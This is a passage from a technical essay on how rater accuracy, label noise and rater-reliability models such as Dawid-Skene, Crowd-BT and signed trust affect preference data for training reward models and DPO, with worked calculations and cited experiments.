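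Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this single bonus with a sliding scale, where pay rises steadily with the score. They measure how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe the rater's effort directly. With n checks, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the single bonus and 1/n under the sliding scale. If those rates held exactly, going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the loss by about 58% with the single bonus and 75% with the sliding scale. They assume that raters dislike risk and can adjust their effort in small steps, which seems reasonable. A sliding scale is also easy to run, and it gives raters well above or below the pass mark a reason to keep trying.

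Both schemes assume that raters could do better if they tried. In the coin-flipping model, a person who scores 60% on pairs with a clear right answer is judging one pair in five properly and guessing the rest. A bonus might well get them to judge more pairs properly. But a conscientious biologist who knows little tax law could also score 60% on tax law questions, and a bonus wouldn't teach them the subject. It might only lead them to ask a chatbot.

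Gold questions also tend to be too easy to reveal low ability. Developers want answers that nobody will dispute, and the simplest way to get them is to choose questions that almost anyone could answer. Failing these questions shows that a rater is inattentive, but a rater who passes may still miss the subtle errors that experts are paid to find. Choosing the questions with a reward model probably makes this worse, since its predictions are most certain for the kinds of pairs it has already learned to rank.

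Developers can get around this by making hard items themselves. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) corrupted legal citations, in some cases altering only the page reference. The researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the errors, which a casual reader would miss. Three legal analysts with litigation experience generally accepted the original citations and rejected the corrupted ones. A developer could do the same with a drug dose or one line of a proof, but would need a separate set of questions for each subject, and at 50 or so questions per set the cost soon adds up. A good score on these questions is better evidence of expertise than a degree, but it isn't a guarantee, because planted errors may be easier to find than the ones language models make on their own.

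## Calculating how much signal random error costs

A developer can use gold questions to estimate each rater's accuracy, then work out how many labels from weaker raters would replace one from an expert. The calculation is simple if errors are random, meaning that they are independent of each other and so cancel out as labels accumulate. Errors that raters share don't cancel, however many labels the developer buys, so the figures here are a best case for weaker raters.

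### Why small drops in accuracy are expensive

Suppose a developer wants to know whether answers about medicines are better when they list side effects first. Perfect raters would choose the answer that lists them first in 60% of pairs, ten points above an even split. Raters with an accuracy of 0.6 would choose it correctly in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of all pairs and by mistake in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, for a total of 52%, which is only two points above an even split.

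More generally, if perfect raters would choose one kind of answer in a share *q* of pairs, raters with accuracy *p* choose it in a share

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = ½ + (2p − 1)(q − ½)

Random error multiplies the true lead, q − ½, by 2p − 1, where p is the rater's accuracy. This factor is 0.2 at an accuracy of 0.6 and zero at 0.5.

A smaller lead is harder to distinguish from luck. When a developer measures a share near one half from n labels, the typical error is about 0.5/√n. For a ten-point lead to be twice that error, the developer needs 100 labels. For a two-point lead, which is a fifth the size, the developer needs 5² = 25 times as many, or 2,500. In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(2p − 1)².

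A reward model learns many such tendencies at once, but random errors weaken each of them in the same way. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) derive how much signal these errors remove in any task with two possible labels, and cite a 1988 result by Angluin and Laird.

| Rater accuracy (p) | Share of the true lead that survives (2p − 1) | Labels needed to match one perfect label | Information per label, in bits | Labels needed to match one label at 0.9 |
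|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.19 | 2.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 11 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 25 | 0.03 | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.007 | 64 |

As rater accuracy falls, the number of labels needed rises slowly at first and then very steeply. A drop from 0.9 to 0.75 multiplies it by 2.6, while the smaller drop from 0.6 to 0.55 multiplies it by four.

Part of this loss is avoidable. In the coin-flipping model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, only a fifth of the labels from a rater who scores 0.6 carry any signal, and this alone would raise the number needed fivefold. The other factor of five arises because the developer doesn't know which labels are guesses. If raters skipped every pair they would have guessed on, they would look at five pairs for each perfect label instead of 25. Google's instruction that GlobalLogic's raters should stop skipping specialised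 prompts could therefore greatly increase the number of pairs they need to look at, at least where raters know that they are guessing.

### The information in one label

Information theory gives a similar answer by another route. A developer with no idea which of two answers is better is missing one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A perfect label supplies the whole bit. A label from a rater with accuracy *p* supplies 1 − H(p), where

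H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the uncertainty that remains after the developer has seen the label. At 0.9 the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the label has supplied 0.53. At 0.6 the developer still faces 60–40 odds, and the label has supplied only 0.03.

For weak raters, the information in a label, 1 − H(p), is very nearly 0.72 × (2p − 1)², so the two measures rank raters alike. One label from a rater who is 90% accurate carries about as much information as 18 labels from a rater who is 60% accurate, while the squared formula puts the ratio at 16. The squared formula is easier to use in a budget, and few developers know their raters' accuracy well enough for the difference to matter.

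### An expert or ten novices

Suppose an expert with an accuracy of 0.9 charges $10 a label and a non-expert charges $1. A budget of $10,000 buys either 1,000 expert labels, which are worth as much as 640 perfect ones, or 10,000 non-expert labels. If the non-experts have an accuracy of 0.6, their labels are worth 400 perfect ones, and the experts are the better buy. If their accuracy is 0.65, their labels are worth 900 perfect ones, and the non-experts are the better buy.

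If experts cost k times as much per label, non-experts are worth hiring when their 2p − 1 exceeds 0.8/√k. The break-even accuracy is about 0.63 if experts cost ten times as much, and 0.78 if they cost only twice as much. The gap in starting pay between GlobalLogic's generalists and super raters was even smaller than twofold. If super raters had an accuracy of 0.9 in their own subjects and worked as fast as generalists, they would be better value in those subjects. Hiring cheap non-experts makes more sense when specialists charge many times more or aren't available.

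A five-point difference in accuracy can change the decision, but most developers can't measure a difference that small. Distinguishing an accuracy of 0.60 from 0.65, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 1,000 gold answers. That is too many for one rater, but a group of twenty could answer fifty each.

A group's average accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose half the members have an accuracy of 0.7 and the others guess at random. The average is 0.6, and if a developer treats all the labels alike, each carries 0.04 of the signal in a perfect label. Dropping the random guessers halves the number of labels but raises the signal in each to 0.16, so the total signal doubles. Identifying the good raters can therefore help more than hiring additional ones.

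### Several raters on one pair

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several of them about the same pair and take the majority verdict. With five raters at 0.6, the majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 = 0.68 (after rounding)

Five people's work has raised accuracy by only eight points. Further improvement is slow as well:

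| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 | Raters needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.62 | about 160 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 | about 40 |
| 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 17 |

Matching an expert's accuracy on one pair thus takes about forty raters with accuracy 0.6, although the earlier table equated one expert label with 16 of theirs. The figure of 16 assumes that each label goes to a new pair. When forty people judge the same pair, the later votes mostly confirm or cancel earlier ones, and recording only the winner treats a 21–19 split the same as 40–0.

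The same comparison works for smaller panels. Five labels with 0.6 accuracy on five different pairs are worth 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 perfect labels. A majority vote of five on a single pair has 0.68 accuracy and is worth 0.13. Giving a 5–0 result more weight than a 3–2 result raises the value to about 0.17. Repetition is even more wasteful with good raters. Three labels with 0.9 accuracy are worth 1.9 perfect labels on separate pairs, but only 0.9 perfect labels as a majority vote on one pair.

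Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, tested this on image classifiers by fixing the total number of labels and varying the number per image. With 35,000 real crowd labels from MS-COCO, a set of photographs of everyday objects, they tried one to seven labels per image, and one gave the best classifier. They also proved that, for tasks with two classes, labelling each example once is the best strategy when workers' accuracy is at least 0.825. This threshold comes from an upper bound on the classifier's error, and single labels also worked best in their experiments at much lower accuracies.

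These results depend on a method that estimates each worker's reliability by comparing their labels with the predictions of the classifier being trained. An older method, by contrast, could compare workers only with one another. In a simulation where 20% of workers were always right and the rest chose at random among ten labels, its results improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, because repeated labels made it possible to identify the reliable workers. Earlier work cited by Khetan and colleagues also found that repeated labelling is worthwhile when workers' accuracy is low enough.

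Whether to repeat labels also depends on the price of a new pair. Khetan and colleagues assume that unlabelled images are free, but a pair of answers needs a prompt. A language model can produce the answers for almost nothing, while writing a realistic question about a rare disease may require a specialist. At a rater accuracy of 0.6, a majority vote of three labels is better value than single labels once a new pair costs more than about 0.7 times as much as a label. At 0.9, the pair would have to cost about four times as much as a label. So repeated labelling is easiest to justify when raters are cheap and inaccurate and questions are expensive.

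Developers also need repeated labels or an expert wherever each judgment has to be right. If a gold question has the wrong answer, developers will misjudge every rater who answers it, and errors in a test set distort every later comparison. Errors matter less in training data, because the model averages over many pairs.

### Why close pairs need better raters

So far each rater has had a single accuracy, but no one is equally accurate on every pair. Almost anyone can tell a good answer from gibberish, and even experts struggle with two competent answers. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this if each rater *r* has a slope, β:

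P(rater r picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s(A) − s(B))))

A high slope means that the rater responds strongly to differences in quality. A rater with a slope of zero picks at random whatever the gap. If A is the better answer, this probability is the rater's accuracy on that pair:

| Gap in quality | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
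| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show what this formula assumes about raters. Each answer has a true quality, which a rater perceives with some personal error, and the rater picks whichever answer seems better. If the difference between the errors on the two answers has a logistic distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Errors are more likely to make the rater pick the worse answer when the two are close in quality. A steeper slope means that the rater's errors are usually smaller.

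For close pairs, 2p − 1 is roughly half the slope times the gap, so halving the slope or the gap quadruples the number of labels needed. If both answers come from the same model, and that model becomes more consistent as it improves, the gaps narrow and accuracy falls even though the raters are as good as before. Accuracy measured on last year's answers, or on gold questions with obvious answers, will then overstate how accurate the raters are on the new pairs.

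Rater mistakes hardly matter when the two answers are almost equally good. But raters can also split evenly over a wide gap in quality, such as a fatal dose in one answer, if dosage barely affects their choices (a slope close to zero). A developer who sees only that raters are split can't distinguish these cases and may throw out the pairs on which an expert would have been most useful.

The developer also cannot repair individual labels afterwards. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how well anyone could detect a reversed label, given the true quality scores and one label per pair. If a label has a 50% chance of being reversed, even the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(gap)), which is 5% for a gap of 3 and 38% for a gap of 0.5.

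### What wrong labels do to trained models

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the usual rate of wrong labels in preference data at 20–40%. Under the squared formula, matching one perfect label takes about 2.8 labels at a 20% error rate and 25 at 40%, so this doubling of the error rate multiplies the number of labels needed by nine. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of conversations released by Anthropic. Such estimates tend to count differences of taste as mistakes, so they are probably too high.

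To measure how much random error weakens training, researchers reverse a known share of labels and train on the result. Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, so they knew the right label for every pair. They had a smaller language model write summaries of Reddit posts and replies in dialogues, corrupted some of the labels and trained the smaller model on them with DPO. Then they counted how often its answers after training beat its answers from before. Up to an error rate of 30%, each additional ten percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points of error lowered it by 20–30 points. Training still helped slightly at an error rate of 45%, but at 50% it made the model worse.

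Gao and colleagues compared purely random reversals with errors that were more common on close pairs. At the same overall error rate, both did about equal damage. Discarding pairs with close scores improved the results when errors clustered in those pairs, even though it removed more than half the data, but it didn't help with purely random reversals. To choose which pairs to discard, Gao and colleagues used the same large reward model that defined the correct labels, which a real developer doesn't have.

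These results appear to contradict the formula. If a share *f* of labels is reversed, the remaining signal is (1 − 2f)², so reversing the first 10% of labels removes 36% of the signal. Going from 30% to 40% removes only another 12% of the original signal. But performance dropped slowly at first and steeply later.

The two are consistent if extra data has diminishing returns. Doubling a dataset often helps about as much at 10,000 labels as at 1,000, so it makes sense to measure the harm from reversals by how many times they have in effect halved the data. Going from no reversals to 10% amounts to 0.6 halvings, going from 30% to 40% amounts to two, and going from 40% to 50% amounts to infinitely many. Performance therefore falls slowly at first and then steeply as reversals approach 50%.

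Luo and colleagues provide newer figures. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on 19,852 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, repeated each run three times, and compared the results with the same model trained on the original labels. The predictions below assume that every halving of the data costs six points:

| Labels reversed | Signal left | Halvings | Predicted win rate | Measured win rate |
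|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 64% | 0.6 | 46.1% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 36% | 1.5 | 41.2% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 16% | 2.6 | 34.1% | 34.5% |

The fit is very close, but the six points were chosen to match the measurements, so it tests only the shape of the decline. Another result in the paper suggests that lost signal isn't the whole explanation. When Luo and colleagues used a training method that gives less weight to labels that conflict with the model's predictions, the win rate stayed between 53% and 55% as reversals rose from 10% to 30%. Evidently the reversed data still held enough signal for this task, and much of the damage occurred because ordinary DPO treats every label as correct.

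A better test would measure the value of extra data separately. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) did this for reward models, though it was not testing the formula. On the safety dataset SafeRLHF, doubling the number of original labels raised accuracy by 2.4–4.7%, depending on the model. Under the formula, reversing 30% of labels should undo 2.6 doublings and so lower accuracy by about 6–12%. In a separate experiment with that many reversals, four reward models lost 6–15% of their accuracy, which is good agreement given that nothing in the prediction was adjusted to fit.

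The formula seems a reasonable guide to the typical loss, but not a reliable one for a particular model. Shen and colleagues found that larger models gain less from extra data, so they should also lose less from reversed labels. But one of the two largest, Llama2-7B, lost the most on SafeRLHF, and on HH-RLHF it lost 21%, against 7–11% for the other three. This may be because a large model can memorise wrong labels that a small one would average out.

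Shen and colleagues describe all four of their datasets as extremely resistant to errors, because most of the reward models kept at least 90% of their accuracy with 30% of labels reversed. This measure makes the models look better than they are, because random guessing already scores 50%. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, one that guesses at random still keeps 71% of it. Compared with that, the 79% that Llama2-7B kept on HH-RLHF is poor.

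*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer and larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered accuracy on a standard test of reward models from 84.3% to 75.7%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%. Randomising half the labels halves the true lead, as an accuracy of 0.75 would, so the model in effect had a quarter of its data, yet its accuracy fell by fewer than nine points.

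A developer who can collect plenty of labels may find this encouraging. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also found that reward models followed much the same trend when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, though its theory requires more comparisons before the trend appears. But the developer risks overlooking how much signal the errors have removed.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models of two sizes on HH-RLHF with up to half the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, a drop few quality checks would catch. The average gap between the scores for chosen and rejected answers was much more sensitive, halving with 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Based on the factor 2p − 1, the gap should halve at 25% for close pairs and sooner for clear ones, so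 the smaller model roughly matched this and the larger one was more robust than predicted.

A smaller gap is a problem because accidental influences on the score don't shrink with it. If they did, a developer could restore the gap by multiplying all the scores by two. In Wu's data, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed, so the reward model relied more on length as the signal for quality weakened.

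Wu then had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, and scored the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half the labels reversed chose no better than random. Yet its own scores for its choices kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

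Wu also found that the effect of wrong labels depends on which pairs they fall on. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed 40% of the reward model's judgments, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps and 44% when half of all labels were reversed at random. People do make more mistakes on close pairs, but this experiment is harsher than real rating. A rater who can't tell two answers apart will guess and be right half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label on those pairs. Errors that all point the same way are no longer random, and collecting more labels with such errors strengthens the reward model's preference for the wrong answer.

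## Estimating each rater's reliability without an answer key

A latent-quality model estimates the right answers and each rater's accuracy together, using only the raters' labels. Unlike gold questions, it doesn't require someone who already knows the answers. This works because accurate raters agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do, as long as their errors are independent.

### How agreement reveals accuracy

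Suppose three raters label the same pairs of answers. Raters 1 and 2 match when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the share of pairs on which they match, a₁₂, satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the left-hand sides, which are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.16 and dividing by 0.12 cancels the terms for raters 2 and 3, leaving (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64. So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and rater 1's accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for rater 2 and 0.6 for rater 3.

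Two raters would not be enough, since one agreement rate can't determine two accuracies. Even with three, 0.64 in the last step has a second square root, −0.8, which would give the raters accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Those accuracies fit the labels exactly as well, so the developer has to assume that the raters are mostly better than chance.

### Dawid and Skene's model

Real raters label different pairs, and their mistakes may depend on which answer is right. In 1979 the statisticians Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that allows for both. They gave each rater a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each label for each possible right answer:

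| | Rater picks A | Rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B is better | 0.4 | 0.6 |

This rater makes more mistakes in favour of A. If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, the two rows should have the same accuracy unless the rater favours one side of the screen. When raters can also call a tie, the matrix has three rows and three columns, and it can reveal a rater who calls ties to avoid choosing.

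Developers could fill in each matrix by counting if they knew the right answers, and they could use the matrices to work out how probable each answer was. Since they know neither, the method starts from a guess at the answers, estimates the matrices from that guess, uses the matrices to revise the answers, and repeats until little changes. Statisticians call this the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

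One round is short enough to do by hand. Here three raters have labelled six pairs, and the starting guess for each pair is the share of raters who picked A:

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Starting probability that A is better | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 3 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.05 |
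| 5 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 6 | B | A | A | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The starting probabilities add up to 3.33, so the six pairs count as 3.33 pairs where A is better and 2.67 where B is. Rater 1 picked A on pairs 1, 2 and 3, which contribute 1 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 2.33 of the 3.33. The estimated probability that rater 1 picks A when A is better is therefore 2.33/3.33 = 0.70. The same count for each rater and each answer gives the first two columns below:

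| | Picks A when A is better | Picks B when B is better | Picks A when A is better, second estimate | Picks B when B is better, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Rater 2 | 0.90 | 0.625 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Rater 3 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Next come the answers. On pair 6, rater 1 picked B and the other two picked A. Before anyone looks at these labels, the probability that A is better is 3.33/6 = 0.556. Multiplying it by the probability of each label gives

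if A is better: 0.556 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.090

if B is better: 0.444 × 0.75 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.047

The new probability that A is better is 0.090/(0.090 + 0.047) = 0.66. Multiplying the labels' probabilities like this assumes that, for a given right answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another rater's mistake more likely.

Pairs 2 and 6 both began with two votes for A and one for B. After one round, A's probability is 0.84 on pair 2 but 0.66 on pair 6, because the vote for B came from rater 3 on pair 2 and from rater 1 on pair 6. When the matrices are estimated again from the new probabilities, rater 3's estimated accuracy is no better than chance, since raters 1 and 2 agree on the first five pairs and rater 3 agrees with them on only two of them.

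Further rounds take the probability of A on pair 6 to 0.55, then 0.45, then 0.36, and eventually to zero. Once rater 3's estimated accuracy falls below one half, a vote for A from rater 3 counts as evidence for B. The method ends up assigning a probability of 1 to the majority being wrong about pair 6 and an accuracy of 100% to rater 1. The only evidence is that rater 3 disagreed with the others on three pairs out of five, which a fair coin would do at least half the time. The calculation is correct, but six pairs are far too few to support these conclusions, and the developer can't tell that from the final probabilities.

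### Versions for comparing answers

Dawid and Skene's model treats every pair as equally hard. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β, which is always positive. The probability of a correct label is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

An ability of zero means the rater is guessing, and a negative ability means the rater is usually wrong. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1.5, but 62% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.25. Because expected accuracy depends on the item's easiness, a rater who happened to get hard items isn't penalised for it.

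Neither model uses the fact that preference labels compare things with hidden quality scores. Crowd-BT, a 2013 model by Chen and colleagues, adds a rater to the Bradley–Terry formula. Writing σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, give it as

P(rater picks A) = η σ(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − η) σ(s(B) − s(A))

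Here η is the probability that the rater reports the comparison correctly rather than backwards. When η is 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model; when it is 0.5, the rater's labels carry no information; and when it is 0, the rater reverses every comparison.

The signed-trust form puts the rater inside the formula instead:

P(rater picks A) = σ(α(s(A) − s(B)))

The parameter α is the rater-specific slope that explains why close pairs need better raters, except that it can now be negative. The developer should ignore a rater whose α is near zero and invert the labels of a rater whose α is negative.

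The two formulas describe different kinds of mistake. Take a rater with η = 0.8 and another with α = 0.57, who do equally well on a pair whose quality scores differ by one:

| Gap in quality | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Signed trust, α = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Crowd-BT suits a careless rater, who sometimes clicks the wrong button no matter how obvious the better answer is, while signed trust suits a rater who struggles with close calls but gets the obvious ones right. Neither suits a non-expert who spots muddled prose immediately but never notices a wrong dose, because that rater's accuracy depends on what kind of error makes one answer worse.

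Crowd-BT also handles biased raters badly. Bugakova and colleagues point out that a rater influenced by irrelevant features, such as which answer is on the left, gets an η near 0.5, so the model ignores all the rater's labels, including the sound ones. Their model, factorBT, assumes that each rater sometimes judges quality and otherwise reacts to features such as position or background design. It estimates how strongly each rater reacts to each feature, but only for features the developer has listed.

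*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when raters differ in ability, estimating those differences gives more precise quality scores than treating all raters alike. The proof uses a version of the trust formula in which every rater is at least somewhat better than chance. It assumes that the formula is right and that the developer has a large number of independent comparisons. With few labels per rater, errors in the estimated abilities could cancel the advantage.

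### What the labels cannot settle

The ambiguity between the two square roots, the second of which turned good raters into bad ones, appears in every model that allows for reversed raters. In the signed-trust form, changing the sign of every quality score and every α leaves all the probabilities the same. The method can sort raters into two opposing camps, but it can't determine from the labels which camp is right.

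*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) tests TriTrust, a method that learns a reward model and a signed trust value for each rater at the same time. The study simulated ten raters in all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and reversed. When reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, TriTrust found the right ranking in about 99% of runs. When the two groups were equal, it did little better than chance, and when reversed raters outnumbered reliable ones, it learned the opposite of the right ranking. Researchers call this requirement the reliable-majority condition, but reliable raters have to outnumber only the reversed ones, and random raters hardly affect the result.

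Even then, the result depends on the starting scores. TriTrust starts with all quality scores equal and all raters equally trusted, so the first update amounts to a vote. When Hosseini and colleagues instead started from large random scores, which favoured one side before any rater was counted, the success rate with a reliable majority fell to about 57%. With three reliable raters and one reversed, it fell from 100% to 36%.

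Dawid and Skene's model fails in the same way. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, simulated three raters with accuracies of 90%, 10% and 10% on multiple-choice questions. With four choices, the two weak raters agree with each other on 28% of questions, because they often choose the same wrong answer, but each agrees with the good rater on only 12%. The weak raters therefore look like the reliable ones. A language model trained on Dawid and Skene's inferred answers to OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions, scored 19.4%, which is below both the 25% expected from guessing and the 44.9% scored by a model trained on all the raw labels.

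A few gold questions can resolve this. The developer sets the probability of the right answer to 1 on those pairs and lets the model estimate the rest, so the model identifies the reliable camp by its agreement with known answers. The gold pairs have to be as hard as the others, though. Some raters are right on easy pairs but usually wrong on hard ones, and easy gold questions would lead the model to rate the wrong camp as reliable.

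The labels also can't show whether a rater is careless or the two answers are close in quality. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) estimates how attentive chatbot users are when asked which of two answers they prefer. The answers come from two different models, and attentive users are expected to pick the stronger model's answer more often. A user who picks it 60% of the time might be fully attentive, with the stronger model giving the better answer 60% of the time. The labels would be the same if the stronger model always gave the better answer but the user paid attention only one time in five and otherwise guessed.

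Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts label a few tens of pairs to find out how often the stronger model really wins. That seems too few, because with 50 labels the typical error is about seven percentage points, and the lead to be measured in this example is ten. Using two models further apart in quality would help, and would also reduce the number of labels needed from each user.

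A harder problem is that these models define reliability as matching the answers that the pool of raters supports. Careless raters match those answers less often, but so do careful raters whose values differ from the pool's. A latent-quality model would probably have scored the strictest psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study as less reliable than the others, even though that psychiatrist's standard was defensible. Worse, signed trust can reverse a rater's votes. If most raters like detailed answers and one consistently likes short ones, that rater's α becomes negative, and the method counts each of their votes for a short answer as a vote for a long one.

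Researchers assume a cause when raters disagree. Xie and colleagues attribute couriers' disagreements about the difficulty of delivery routes to differences in expertise, not preference. That may be reasonable for delivery routes, but they couldn't have told from the labels if preference was the cause instead.

Sorting raters into groups with different values would need richer data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, reports a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three are necessary. For example, if half the raters want brevity, half want detail and each labels one pair, the labels split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about length. Latent-quality models avoid this problem only by assuming that all raters are trying to report the same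 underlying truth.

### The data these models need

The developer has to record who made each label, information that many public datasets omit. Without it, a method can still estimate an overall error rate, but not each rater's.

Raters also need to label some of the same pairs. Hosseini and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough for the labels to determine all the scores and trust values, apart from their scale, starting point and overall sign. A chain of comparisons must link all the answers, and a chain of shared pairs must link all the raters whose labels carry information. A developer could have every rater label a small common set of pairs and spread the remaining labels over new pairs.

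A reward model can partly replace this overlap. What it learns from one rater's pairs changes its predictions about another's, so the developer can compare each rater with the predictions, as Khetan and colleagues did with image labels. REALM uses this idea to train a language model on questions with K possible answers:

P(rater picks answer y) = β × (model's probability of y) + (1 − β)/K

TriTrust models each rater as partly a copy of the model being trained and partly a random guesser, and training adjusts each rater's β along with the model. TriTrust also runs without shared pairs, although its proof doesn't cover that case.

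The most common weak point is having too few labels per rater. About 55 questions with known answers are enough to distinguish a rater who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. Suppose the developer has no such questions and instead compares each rater with a single colleague who is right 70% of the time. The better rater agrees with the colleague on 62% of pairs and the worse one on 54%. Because the difference is now eight points instead of 20, distinguishing them equally well takes about 400 shared pairs. Using several colleagues per pair would reduce this number, but working without an answer key clearly requires a lot of labels.

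MultiPref, the dataset with both expert and crowd labels, averages about 184 labels per rater. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, fitted Dawid and Skene's model to it and found a tail of raters with very low estimated reliability. They attribute most of these low estimates to raters having labelled only a few pairs, so a developer who dismissed everyone with a low score would mainly be dismissing newcomers.

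### Using the estimates in training

The simplest use of reliability estimates is to replace the majority vote with the most probable answer. Huang and colleagues do this in RGPO, which drops a pair from training if the inferred answer is a tie. RGPO weights each remaining pair by how much its raters agree, counting reliable raters more. The weighting is gentle, since a pair with evenly divided raters still gets a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.88 for a pair with unanimous raters.

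A second approach keeps every label but estimates the probability that it is correct. In Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, this estimate combines the rater's reliability η with p, the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded label:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Training then treats the label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w. Each rater's reliability becomes the average w of their labels, and the two steps alternate as in Dawid and Skene's method. With DPO, the resulting push towards the recorded label is proportional to w − p, whereas ordinary DPO pushes in proportion to 1 − p:

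| Rater's reliability (η) | Model's probability for the label (p) | Probability that the label is correct (w) | Push in RE-PO | Push in ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

When the model gives both answers equal probability, a label from the better rater has four times as much effect on training as one from the weaker rater. When the model gives the other answer a much higher probability, it has about twelve times as much. This weighting protects the model against careless mistakes, but it also removes more than two-thirds of the effect of a good rater's label when that rater correctly disagrees with the model, which is the kind of label experts are hired to provide. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers raters' true reliability if the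 model's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated, a condition that fails on specialised subjects where the model is confidently wrong.

Robust DPO, by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), corrects for a known share of reversed labels without identifying anybody. If that share is ε, it replaces the usual loss with

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

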